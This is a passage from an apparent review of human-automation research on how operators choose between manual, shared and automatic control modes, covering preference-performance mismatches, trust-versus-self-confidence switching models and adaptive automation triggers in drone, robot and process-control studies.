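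The votes may reflect effort more than success, though. On the real arm, the votes and the workload ratings put the modes in the same order, but the two blends are in the opposite order for success. In simulation, the favourite also had the lowest workload. People might have preferred whichever mode tired them least, and here the less tiring modes were usually more successful. Separating effort from success would require testing a mode that is easy to use but fails more often.

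The blinding was probably also imperfect, because anyone who let go of the stick and saw the arm keep moving would have realised that the robot was helping. But it did stop people from choosing a mode by its label, such as "manual control", which might have appealed to them before they tried it.

Zhou and colleagues report the votes and success rates for the whole group, so it isn't clear whether the six people who preferred takeover were the ones who did best with it. The differences between the three shared arrangements are also based on very few votes. In each setting, only the favourite ranked significantly above hand control.

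### One operator who preferred to steer

Zhou and colleagues also tested a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who used large joysticks and buttons that he could operate with his remaining shoulder movement. He had used robot arms extensively in earlier studies. In simulation, sharing control with the model raised his success rate by 8.3 per cent and cut his task times by 16.9 per cent. With the real arm, sharing control made him 15.5 per cent faster, and he succeeded just as often. He still ranked hand control first in both settings.

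Workload explains his ranking with the real arm. He rated the workload of hand control at 27.5 and that of the shared arrangements at between 36.7 and 44.2, so he gave up some speed for an arrangement he found easier. In simulation he still preferred to steer, although takeover and the agreement-based blend were less work for him and more successful than hand control. The simulation result is the clearest case of a preference-performance dissociation among these experiments, but it concerns one person.

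Zhou and colleagues suspect that his expertise explains it. He had years of practice with hand control and no training in sharing control with the model, and he didn't know which arrangement he was using. If so, his preference might change after a few weeks. But the researchers also cite an earlier study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some users chose to keep control even though this didn't give the best performance.

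Such users are not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who uses a robot arm to drink from a cup may care more about deciding how it moves than about saving a few seconds. A drone operator's preference deserves less weight when other people bear the consequences, because the crew in the valley presumably wants the fastest safe search, whichever mode the operator prefers.

### Misjudging one's own performance

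People can also prefer the wrong mode because they don't know how well they did in it. Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence of this in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, although they emphasise a different result. Twenty people, nearly all from a Swedish university, played a caregiver visiting an older person through a robot with a camera and a screen. A small humanoid robot played the older person.

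In the low automation mode, participants steered and the robot slowed down near obstacles. In the high automation mode, they selected a destination on a map and the robot found its own way, though they could take over the steering. The simple task was to find the resident, exchange a few words and return to the charger. The complex task was to inspect the home, including checking whether the front door was closed, whether the kitchen tap was running and whether anything on the floor could cause a fall.

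| Task | Mode | Self-rated success (1–5) | Completed every subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Low automation | 3.74 | 19 of 20 |
| Simple | High automation | 4.32 | 17 of 20 |
| Complex | Low automation | 4.50 | 10 of 20 |
| Complex | High automation | 4.16 | 11 of 20 |

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that more automation improved performance in the simple task and less automation improved it in the complex one. Participants' ratings of their own performance, confidence and frustration follow this pattern. But in each task, slightly fewer participants completed all the work in the mode where they rated their performance higher. These differences of one or two people are too small to establish that either mode was better, so the claim that the best mode depends on complexity is based on what participants believed about their performance.

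The discrepancy between the two tasks is larger. When steering the robot themselves, participants rated their own performance 3.74 on the simple task, which nearly everyone completed, and 4.50 on the complex task, which half of them failed to complete. This is probably because they couldn't tell what they had missed. Only 8 of 20 spotted the object on the floor in the robot's path with low automation, and 9 did with high automation. Some skipped the floor inspection, possibly because they assumed they had already seen most of the floor on the way.

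A drone operator could make the same error. If her drones pass over the missing crew without detecting them, she may think the search went smoothly and come to like the mode she used. Telling operators after each mission what they missed would give their preferences a better basis. Researchers could test how much this feedback matters by asking operators which mode they prefer before and after receiving it.

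The completion figures for the complex task also don't cleanly separate the modes, because 9 participants took over the steering in the high automation mode, compared with 3 in the simple task. If a participant did more than half of the work by steering, Olatunji and colleagues counted the trial as a success for low automation. The overall usability score was slightly higher for high automation (59.0 against 56.9 out of 100), but it combines opinions on learning, complexity and confidence, and is a poor substitute for asking participants which mode they would choose.

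### Two findings that fall short of a mismatch

Airline pilots' preference for management by consent may seem to be at odds with their performance in an experiment that Olson and Sarter published in 2001. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents and had to approve what the automation proposed in response to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction included incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a reasonable instruction in an inappropriate way.

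Pilots often missed these conflicts, particularly when the problem lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and most of all when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Something similar could happen in the search mission if accepting a detour also reset the drone's altitude. The operator would see the new route she was looking for and approve it, with no particular reason to check the altitude.

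This is good evidence that management by consent can fail, but not that pilots would have performed better in another mode, because every pilot worked with consent. Under management by exception, a pilot who overlooks a conflict also lets the action go ahead. Consent would be worse only if the requests for approval distracted pilots or gave them a false sense of having checked, and testing that would require an experiment with both modes. The pilots who stated the preference did so in a separate survey.

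The experiment weakens one reason for preferring consent. Pilots most often said they liked the control it gave them, but the right to refuse an action is of little use to someone who can't tell when to refuse. Better feedback could make the preference more sensible without changing the mode.

A 2023 driving-simulator experiment at Purdue University tested directly for a mismatch between the mode drivers prefer and the mode in which they perform best. Twenty-one people with an average age of 25, nearly all students, drove for about half an hour along a rural road. They encountered an old tyre, a construction zone, a burst of heavy rain and wind, and a deer that walked out from behind a parked lorry. Afterwards, they said what help they would want from a car in such situations. About 43 per cent wanted automatic braking but wanted to steer themselves. Two wanted no help controlling the car.

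The researchers compared these answers with how hard each person braked, how sharply they steered and how fast they approached the deer. Of the two drivers who wanted no help, one was the only driver in the group to hit the deer, while the other avoided it comfortably. Two people who wanted only braking help had steered very abruptly, and one who wanted steering help seemed not to need it. The researchers interpreted several of these cases as mismatches between the help drivers wanted and how they drove.

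That interpretation needs a lot of caution. The researchers used no inferential statistics, so they had no estimate of how many such cases would arise by chance. They also judged each driver against the others rather than against a fixed standard for safe driving. Each driver met the deer only once, which makes it hard to tell poor skill from bad luck. The interview question covered all the obstacles, but the driving data came only from the encounter with the deer.

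More fundamentally, nobody drove with any of the assistance. The experiment could identify people who may have misjudged their need for help, but it couldn't show that they would have driven better with it. The driver who hit the deer might have avoided it with automatic steering, or might have steered against the automation and hit the deer anyway. A proper test would have each person meet several comparable obstacles with and without each kind of help, then choose which kind to use on another drive.

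### When the best mode depends on the measure

So far, "best" has meant the mode with the highest success rate or the most targets. An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows that the answer can change with the measure. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy targets on a tight schedule. Nine were serving US Air Force officers or members of an officer training programme. Each participant flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or a change to the target list, and one with 13.

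Three people worked in each of four modes. They saw the schedule as a table in the manual mode and as a coloured chart in the timeline mode. In the suggestion mode, the chart also highlighted periods that would probably be too busy and recommended delaying particular attacks. In these three modes, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. In the fourth mode, management by exception, the system armed and fired them itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

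| Measure | Best mode | Worst mode | p-value across modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | Exception | Suggestion | 0.076 |
| Time that drones spent waiting for attention | Exception | Suggestion | 0.018 |
| Speed of answering messages (spare attention) | Timeline | Manual | 0.002 |
| Wrong targets destroyed | Timeline and suggestion | Manual and exception | 0.878 |

Management by exception did well on several measures, but its advantage in mission score was modest. In the busier mission, it scored higher than the suggestion mode but did not differ significantly from the manual and timeline modes. In the quieter mission, no modes differed significantly. With three people in each mode, one unusually good or bad operator could change a mode's average considerably.

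The most serious mistake was to attack a target that headquarters had removed from the list, which in a real war could mean killing civilians or friendly troops. Mitchell and colleagues say in their summary that management by exception led to more of these attacks, but their detailed results are less clear. Only eight such attacks occurred in the whole experiment, seven of them in the busier missions, and the difference between modes was far from statistically significant. Operators in the manual mode, who fired every weapon themselves, did no better than those in management by exception.

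Operators who kept to schedule may also have had more opportunities to make this error, because they could attack a removed target only if a drone had reached it. Wrong attacks as a share of these opportunities would be a fairer measure than a raw count. Operators working by exception did correctly cancel 13 attacks. Mitchell and colleagues still suspect that the veto mode made operators complacent, which is plausible but hard to establish from so few errors.

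Cummings and Mitchell consider the suggestion mode the closest equivalent to management by consent, and note that it did worst here, whereas consent did best in the experiment by Ruff and colleagues. These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Under consent, the system would have proposed an attack and carried it out once the operator agreed. The suggestion mode, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, proposed changes to the schedule and left the attacks to the operator.

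The poor results in the suggestion mode came from the highlighted chart, which drew operators' attention to problems far in the future. Operators could ask headquarters to postpone an attack, and the chance of approval fell from nearly certain 15 minutes before the deadline to zero just before it. They tried to fix the whole schedule, made too many requests and neglected the drones that needed immediate attention. A different display might have avoided this without changing who decides and who acts.

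The researchers measured neither trust nor preference, and each participant used only one mode, so the experiment can't show that trust or preference diverges from performance. It does show that researchers need to choose a performance measure before they can judge whether operators prefer the wrong mode.

### How many successes is a serious error worth?

One way to combine success and serious errors is to put both on a single scale. Suppose, as an illustration, that management by exception succeeds in 90 per cent of missions and leads to a catastrophic error in 4 per cent, while management by consent succeeds in 80 per cent and leads to a catastrophic error in 1 per cent. The remaining missions fail harmlessly. Let *k* be the number of successful missions that one catastrophic error cancels out. The average value of a mission is then

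$$\text{exception: } 0.90 - 0.04k \qquad\qquad \text{consent: } 0.80 - 0.01k$$

Consent is better when

$$0.80 - 0.01k > 0.90 - 0.04k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k > \frac{0.10}{0.03} \approx 3.3$$

If each error cancels out two successes, management by exception does slightly better than management by consent, at 0.82 against 0.78. If each error cancels out ten, management by consent does clearly better, at 0.70 against 0.50.

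The value of *k* depends on the mission. If the drones only take photographs, a catastrophic error might mean losing an aircraft, and *k* could be quite low. If they carry weapons, most people would set it far above 3.3. Cummings and Mitchell make no such calculation, but they similarly suggest that management by exception may be unacceptable where a wrong automated action would have severe consequences, as with the release of a weapon, but could suit reconnaissance.

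Mission scores already depend on a judgement about how serious each error is. Mitchell and colleagues deducted points for attacks on the wrong targets, and management by exception still had the highest score. A larger deduction for those attacks could change how the modes rank on the same missions.

This matters for any claim that operators prefer the wrong mode. In the example, an operator who thinks one catastrophic error outweighs ten successes should prefer consent. A researcher who counts only successful missions would record a mismatch between preference and performance, even though the operator chose the better mode by her own standard. To show that the operator is mistaken, the researcher would have to find out how she weighs the outcomes, or agree on the weights with her beforehand.

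Even operators who weigh the outcomes correctly can misjudge which mode is best, because catastrophic errors are so rare that many operators may never see one. Researchers face the same difficulty. They would need about 420 missions in each mode, compared with six in the experiment with four drones, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4 and 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

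## What makes an operator switch modes?

An operator deciding whether to switch modes almost never knows the error rate of each one. According to the most influential account of switching, she instead compares her trust in the automation with her confidence in herself. For example, she leaves a route planner on if she trusts it more than her own route-drawing, and takes over otherwise.

### Trust minus self-confidence

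John Lee and Neville Moray published the main evidence for this in 1994, and Lee's thesis describes the same work. Participants again ran the simulated pasteurisation plant, which had three automatic controllers. This time they rated their confidence in controlling the plant by hand as well as their trust in the automation, and the researchers recorded how much they used each controller. People tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't.

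Lee and See report that trust in a particular controller was statistically independent of self-confidence, so an operator can rate both high or both low.

The comparison wasn't the whole story, though. Lee and Moray's model also needed the operator's previous use of the controller and a personal bias towards one kind of control. In simplified form:

$$U_t = \phi\,U_{t-1} + A\,(T_t - S_t) + B + a_t$$

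Here $U_t$ is the share of trial *t* spent in automatic control, $T_t$ is trust, $S_t$ is self-confidence, *B* is the personal bias and $a_t$ is what the model leaves unexplained. The φ term represents inertia, meaning that people who used the controller on the last trial tend to use it on this one.

The 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of variance quoted earlier therefore overstates how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. Someone who leaves the heater on automatic for thirty trials is easy to predict from habit alone, whatever she thinks of it. The relation still held when Lee repeated the experiment with different faults. The biases in that experiment also corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation, which suggests that *B* is more than a number added to make the equation fit.

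Comparing trust in the automation with self-confidence is a sensible way to choose a mode if both are accurate, but self-confidence often isn't. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation was based on participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet participants still had more confidence in themselves. In another comparison, students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to hand tasks to automation. The researcher attributed the difference to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. Experiments on students may therefore underestimate how readily professionals switch automation on.

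Self-confidence also affects how people react to automation's mistakes. When a navigation aid made errors, trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Drivers in the familiar city could rely on their own knowledge of the streets instead.

### A rule for choosing

A logistic rule turns the comparison into a probability. With trust *T* and self-confidence *S* both on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the operator chooses automatic control is

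$$P(\text{automatic}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(T-S)}}$$

The number *k* determines how sharply she responds to the difference. If *k* is 5 and *S* is 0.5, trust of 0.7 gives a 73 per cent chance of automatic control, and trust of 0.4 gives 38 per cent. With *k* at 20, the same trust values would give 98 and 12 per cent, so she would nearly always choose automatic control when trust was above *S* and avoid it when trust was below.

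The rule gives 50 per cent whenever trust and self-confidence are equal, so it gives the same result for an operator at 0.8 on both, who has two good options, and an operator at 0.2 on both, who expects to fail either way. Lee and See cite a driving study in which low trust combined with low self-confidence increased workload.

The rule has a more serious problem if the operator applies it afresh every few seconds. If she reconsidered every 10 seconds, with a 73 per cent chance of choosing automatic each time, she would change modes about nine times in a four-minute trial. Real operators seem to switch far less often.

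### Why operators stay where they are

Lee and Moray (1992) describe an extreme case in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*. When disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, and the rest continued manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching can't explain why they stayed in manual. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual.

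Lee and Moray interpret this as a bias towards persisting with manual control. The two situations weren't quite equivalent, because operators had to take over when the automation stopped working, whereas operators struggling by hand could keep hoping to get the plant under control. Still, the result is worrying for supervisory control, where automation is often the intended fallback when the person can't cope.

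Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a model with more explicit reasons for operators to stay in their current mode. They fitted it to a later experiment in which 24 people ran a similar plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. After fault-free trials, faults grew steadily worse over ten trials, affecting automatic control on one day and manual control on another. Half the participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise.

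The model's operator goes through the following steps:

1. She updates her belief about how capable the automation is, and does the same for her own manual control. If she can observe the capability, her belief closes part of the gap to the truth. The fitted model closes half of the gap per step with meaningful sound, but only a tenth with noise.
2. Her trust and self-confidence move towards these beliefs, with some random variation.
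3. She subtracts self-confidence from trust. Gao and Lee call the result her preference, although nobody asked participants which mode they preferred.
4. She switches only if the difference passes a threshold. If she is in automatic control, self-confidence has to exceed trust by the threshold before she takes over. If she is in manual control, trust has to exceed self-confidence by the same amount before she switches back.

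Because of the threshold, an operator needs more trust to return to automation than she had when she left it. Gao and Lee give the threshold as 0.27. If her self-confidence is 0.6, for example, she takes over when trust falls below 0.33 but doesn't go back until it rises above 0.87.

Participants spent either nearly all or nearly none of each trial in automatic control, as expected if switching depends on a threshold. Every trial started in automatic, so those who had switched to manual had to do so again at the start of each one. They were evidently sticking to a decision, since doing nothing would have left them in automatic.

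The model explained between 74 and 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions. Gao and Lee also changed one setting at a time in one condition, and the results give some idea of which settings mattered.

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| As fitted | 79% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Very high threshold | 4% |
| Trust and self-confidence follow beliefs with no inertia | 77% |
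| No initial bias | 77% |
| Strong initial bias towards manual control | 75% |
| Strong initial bias towards automatic control | 29% |

The threshold matters a great deal, but adding inertia in trust and self-confidence makes almost no further difference. (Some delay remains even without inertia, because beliefs still lag behind events.) The results suggest that operators may stay in a mode mainly because they want a clear reason to switch, and less because their trust is slow to react. However, the researchers chose the model's settings partly by how well they fit the same data, so the percentages don't measure how well the model would predict a new group of operators.

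Gao and Lee say that operators in these experiments were biased towards automatic control, whereas the conference paper found a bias towards manual control. The table shows that removing the initial bias lowered the model's performance by only 2 percentage points, so the evidence for a bias towards automation is weak. A general tendency to stay in the current mode could look like either bias, depending on which mode operators were in when the researchers started counting.

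### Workload, effort and habit

The logistic rule can accommodate these influences with three more terms:

$$P(\text{automatic}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[k(T-S)\, +\, w\, +\, b\, +\, c\,m]}}$$

A positive workload term *w* pushes the operator towards automation. Habit or personal bias *b* can push either way. The switching cost *c* pushes the operator to stay in the current mode *m*, which is +1 if the automation is on and −1 if it is off.

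The operator in the earlier example, with trust of 0.4 and self-confidence of 0.5, had a 38 per cent chance of choosing automation. All the numbers added here are also illustrative.

| What is added | Chance of automatic control |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| Heavy workload (*w* = 1) | 62% |
| A long habit of flying by hand (*b* = −1) | 18% |
| Costly switching (*c* = 1.5), automation already on | 73% |
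| Costly switching (*c* = 1.5), automation off | 12% |

The operator's opinions of the automation and of herself are the same in the last two rows, and only her current mode differs.

A higher workload can also increase an operator's need for automation without making her more likely to turn it on. Suppose heavy radio traffic adds 1 to *w* but also raises the effort of switching by 1, from 1.5 to 2.5, because every menu now takes her away from a call. If she is flying by hand, her chance of switching to automation stays at 12 per cent.

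The evidence on workload was mixed until researchers asked people how hard they found the task. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments. In the first, people managed a simulated warehouse at two levels of difficulty. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more, but difficulty did not affect how much people used it. Self-confidence didn't change with difficulty either, so the harder version may not have felt much harder.

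In the second experiment, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and automation use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, which used the same task, perceived workload influenced automation use, as did changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. The *w* in the rule should therefore stand for how busy the operator feels, since a designer who only counts drones or radio calls may miss when the operator wants to hand over control.

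Some switches have little to do with any of these terms. Lee and See note that operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how the system behaves. Our operator might turn the planner on over flat ground, where she doesn't need it, to see what it does.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three ways the choice can go wrong. An operator may not realise she has a choice, may misjudge how well one of the options would do, or may knowingly pick the worse one. The logistic rule mostly describes the second. The people who stayed in manual control until the plant failed could have made any of these errors, and their mode alone doesn't show which. Parasuraman and Riley accept that trust, workload and risk can all influence use, but say that interactions between them and large differences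 between people make use hard to predict.

### When a robot starts to fail

Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco and colleagues studied mode switching by people operating robots remotely, who could let the robot drive or take more control themselves. In *Effects of Changing Reliability on Trust of Robot Systems* (2012), the robot's autonomous driving became unreliable at different points in a run. These drops in reliability affected both the operators' trust and how often and when they switched modes.

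Their next experiment, *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early failures lowered trust at the time, but this mostly did not show up in the questionnaires at the end. The researchers also gave some operators feedback on how confident the robot was. This feedback changed how operators divided the driving with the robot, independently of their trust in it.

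That last result is hard to explain with any rule based on trust alone. The feedback may have helped operators recognize when to take over without changing their opinion of the robot. A driver can trust a robot and still take the controls for one awkward corner. The swarm experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since participants' trust was only slightly lower when the algorithm was steering than when they were. A low trust rating at the moment of a switch would be decent evidence that distrust caused it, but operators may also switch for other reasons.

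### Following the prompts or keeping one's own rhythm

An operator can also take work back from the automation without pressing a mode button. Cummings, Clare and Hart studied this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, using a simulation where one person supervised several unmanned vehicles of different kinds. The vehicles' algorithms allocated tasks and planned routes among themselves. From time to time the automation prompted the operator to consider a new plan, and the experiment compared three increasing rates of replanning.

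Rapid replanning could cause high workload and poorer overall system performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and made their own rapid replans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the automation and performed better. Negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general were associated with poor performance.

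Suppose an operator takes 15 seconds to examine a plan. If she gets a new plan every minute, examining them takes up a quarter of her time, and if she gets one every 30 seconds, it takes up half. The extra plan is worth examining only if something has changed in those 30 seconds that the previous plan didn't allow for.

It is less certain whether keeping their own rhythm caused these operators' poor results. The experimenters controlled the rate of replanning, but the operators decided whether to go along with the prompts. Operators whose missions were already going badly had more reason to keep asking for new plans, and gaming experience could have separately improved both cooperation and performance. Instructing randomly chosen operators to follow the prompts would settle this.

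This also doesn't mean operators should accept every plan. The paper's reason for keeping a human involved is that automation is brittle, meaning it can fail in situations its designers didn't foresee. An operator who considers a plan when prompted and rejects it is still cooperating with the schedule. In the search mission, she might reject a new division of the valley because a farmer has just reported a parachute and the algorithm's data doesn't include that report.

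### Poor help used too much, good help too little

The errors discussed so far come from operators misjudging the automation or themselves. Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022), in *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, raise the possibility that an operator could know the odds and still choose badly. They studied interfaces that offer suggestions or adjust what the user enters. They start from a finding in economics and psychology that people overreact to unlikely events and underreact to likely ones. A probability weighting function describes this by replacing each probability with the weight it gets in the decision.

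If users treat help this way, we would expect them to overuse inaccurate help and underuse accurate help. Cockburn and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study to measure the bias, and the results matched both predictions.

A simple weighting function shows how this might happen:

$$W(p) = \frac{p^{0.6}}{p^{0.6} + (1-p)^{0.6}}$$

The exponent of 0.6 is an illustration. It turns a probability of 15 per cent into a weight of about 26 per cent, and 85 per cent into about 74 per cent. Now consider two imaginary route planners:

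| | Good planner | Poor planner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 85% | 15% |
| Time saved when right | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Time lost when wrong | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| True average result | 2.5 seconds saved | 2.5 seconds lost |
| Result as the operator weighs it | 3 seconds lost | 3 seconds saved |

The operator gives too much weight to rare outcomes, so she rejects the good planner because of its rare mistakes and uses the poor one because of its rare successes. Her choices depend on the payoffs as much as on the planners' accuracy. If being right and being wrong had equal stakes, this function would lead her to the correct choice for both planners.

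The account may not transfer directly to supervisory control. A drone operator usually learns how reliable her planner is by working with it. If its failures are rare, she may not have seen one yet and could easily give the possibility of failure no weight.

Inconsistent choices could also explain this pattern. Under the logistic rule, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are perfectly accurate still uses the worse option some of the time, as with the 38 per cent in the first example. Since people should never use poor help and always use good help, any inconsistency makes them use poor help too much and good help too little. Some under-use may also come from self-confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, observe that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so that person and alarm together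 detect problems less well than the alarm would alone. They discuss the same comparison of trust with self-confidence as a possible reason.

How often operators use the good planner in the table could show whether they give rare failures too much weight or just choose inconsistently. An operator who knows the odds and payoffs but chooses inconsistently should still use it more than half of the time, because it saves time on average, while one who gives rare failures too much weight should use it less than half of the time.

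## Should the operator or the system choose the mode?

The people who ran the pasteurisation plant by hand until it failed could have switched to automatic control with very little effort. If operators hold on to a mode that isn't working, an obvious remedy is to let the system switch modes for them. The system then has to detect when operators need a different mode, and they have to cope with changes they didn't ask for.

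### The case for each side

Adaptable automation lets the operator choose the mode, and she usually knows more about the purpose of the mission than the system does. For example, she might take manual control of one drone because she has seen something orange between the trees. In the station's data, the drone would appear to be behind schedule, and an automatic switch would send it back to its route while she was taking a closer look. A mode change also can't surprise her if she makes it herself.

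But choosing a mode is one more task, and she has the least time for it when she most needs to hand over the detours. An adaptive system can change the mode without her attention, even when the link to the drones has failed and she can't act.

The system has to infer when the operator needs help, though, and because she usually doesn't, even a fairly accurate system would often be wrong when it switched modes. Suppose she is overloaded in 10 of every 100 minutes, and the system detects overload in 8 of those minutes but also wrongly detects it in 9 of the other 90. More than half of its switches would then come when she was coping.

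Automatic switching can cause mode confusion. If the control station switches from management by consent to management by exception while the operator is on the radio, she may not realise that a detour she ignores will now go ahead.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) provides some indirect evidence for this problem. It summarises a series of US Air Force experiments in which participants used a drone simulator to assign new targets to drones and then plan the routes. They did both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Mixed levels also hurt performance in a follow-up with a heavier workload, and the researchers suspect that mode errors were the cause. The experimenters set these levels, so the results don't show what automatic switching does. But a system that raises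 the level of one task at a time will produce the same mixtures mid-mission.

### How an adaptive trigger works

A trigger is the rule that determines when an adaptive system changes the mode. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013), an Air Force thesis, compared two triggers on the same simulator. Participants counted green diamonds in images, clicked on red aircraft that appeared on a map, assigned targets, planned routes and responded to warning lights.

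Only the image task's level of automation varied. At the low level, participants chose the count from eight options, and at the medium level the system highlighted the option it recommended. At the high level, participants could only accept or reject a single count, and the system accepted it if they had not responded after 20 seconds. At the low and medium levels, an unanswered image counted as a miss.

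The simpler trigger worked as follows:

1. **Measure.** The system timed each completed task.
2. **Threshold.** It compared the time with an expected range, such as 10 to 13 seconds for an image. A slow task scored +1, a fast one −1 and anything in between 0.
3. **Delay.** It added the score to a tally that started at 2. Nothing happened until the tally reached 5 or 0.
4. **Change.** At 5 the image task became one level more automated, and at 0 one level less. A message announced the change, and the tally went back to 2.

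The system therefore added help after three slow tasks in a row and removed it after two fast ones. A longer delay would prevent changes after a brief slip, but an overloaded operator would wait longer for help, which might arrive after the busy period had ended.

Speed can also be a misleading measure. In an earlier experiment on this simulator, a participant reported hurrying through the easy warning lights. The fast responses kept the level of automation low, as they would for someone who was coping well, while the participant's harder and more important work suffered.

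Many of Miller's participants had a different complaint, that the system reacted only after they had begun to do badly. They wanted it to account for upcoming work. A trigger based on workload could do this, for example by counting the images in the queue, but it would also give more automation to people who would have managed without it.

### Does the timing of the changes matter?

Ruff and Calhoun report two experiments in which participants did better on the image task when the automation level adapted to their performance than when it stayed fixed. In the first, participants also preferred the adaptive arrangement and felt it reduced their workload. However, any change of level might have made them more alert, whether or not it came when they needed it.

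*Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of changing the level of automation in a study of 24 people. The level changed with performance for one group and after set times for the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

This weakens the claim that the trigger helped by responding to people's needs, but it doesn't refute it. With 12 people in each group, a difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, for an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The performance-based group also had significantly more changes of level, so the groups differed in more than timing. The researchers recommend giving each person in the timed group the same sequence of changes as a partner in the performance-based group.

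A similar doubt applies to *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009). Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. They also answered radio messages and pressed a key when an icon moved on the map. In the adaptive condition, the system switched on automatic target recognition halfway through the mission if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements. In the static condition, it did so at the same point for everyone.

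Static and adaptive automation both improved change detection and situation awareness and lowered workload compared with manual work. Adaptive automation had larger benefits for change detection and workload, but this advantage can't have come from giving help only to those who needed it. The threshold was so high that the automation came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, giving people the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Excluding the people who didn't get this help left the results unchanged.

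### When operators set the level themselves

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had the same people use the Air Force simulator with both adaptable and adaptive automation. Participants set the automation level of the image task themselves in some trials, while a performance-based trigger set it in others. Choosing the level raised their workload, but they detected changes on the map better and felt more confident in their decisions.

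Ruff and Calhoun report that the gain in change detection was slight, and that people took slightly longer over the images when they also had to manage the level. The gain is still interesting because the automation didn't help with change detection under either arrangement. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level keeps operators involved and alert to the unexpected. If so, part of the extra workload is useful, and removing it to make the job easier might leave operators less involved and alert.

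The choices also depended on personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, where they had to respond only to veto a recommendation, while less extraverted participants chose a level that required their consent. A single trigger for everyone can't account for such differences.

### Giving important tasks more weight

Miller's other trigger was meant to stop easy tasks from hiding poor work on important ones. It multiplied each score by a weight based on the task's priority and frequency. A red aircraft had a weight of 5, assigning targets or planning routes had a weight of 6, and an image or a warning light had a weight of 1. The tally started at 4, and the level changed when it reached 8 or 0.

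Thirty-two people, 26 of them military employees, each worked with one of the triggers for three 15-minute trials. The weighted trigger made no significant difference to accuracy or speed on any task. For example, people got 69 per cent of images right with it and 68 per cent without it. Those who used the weighted trigger did report that the automation surprised them less often (p = 0.02).

That result could easily be due to chance, because it was the only significant difference among 12 ratings. Ratings of trust and of the automation's ability differed in the same direction, but not significantly. People in the weighted group were also somewhat more likely to say that the changes matched their performance, but that difference was far from significant (p = 0.29).

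They were less surprised even though the level changed nearly twice as often, about 7.8 times per trial compared with 4.2. Miller suggests that the weighted trigger may have been too sensitive. A likely reason, based on her figures, is that one ordinary planning job could raise the level of automation and then immediately lower it. People in the weighted group took an average of 10.7 seconds to assign targets, which counted as slow, and 25.2 seconds to plan the routes, which counted as fast. With a weight of 6, either result could change the level by itself.

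The expected time for red aircraft was also inaccurate. It ranged from 6 to 9 seconds, but people clicked on them after 3.9 seconds on average, so noticing one was usually counted as unusually good performance. A fairer test of weighting would first set the expected times using the response times of people doing this version of the tasks.

### A robot that can take over

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested automatic switching with a robot that people could drive by joystick or send to a destination. The trigger compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would have chosen. It smoothed the difference like this:

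$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is the current shortfall in speed and $E_t$ is the smoothed shortfall. The largest possible shortfall was 0.1 metres per second, so a single bad reading raised $E_t$ by at most 0.006. If the robot stopped completely, $E_t$ would take 20 readings to rise from zero past the threshold of 0.07.

In a pilot test, this version still switched modes far too often. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with graded categories and added a rule against switching while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably getting out of a tight spot. When the shortfall was large and the robot wasn't reversing, the system switched to the other mode and sounded an alarm.

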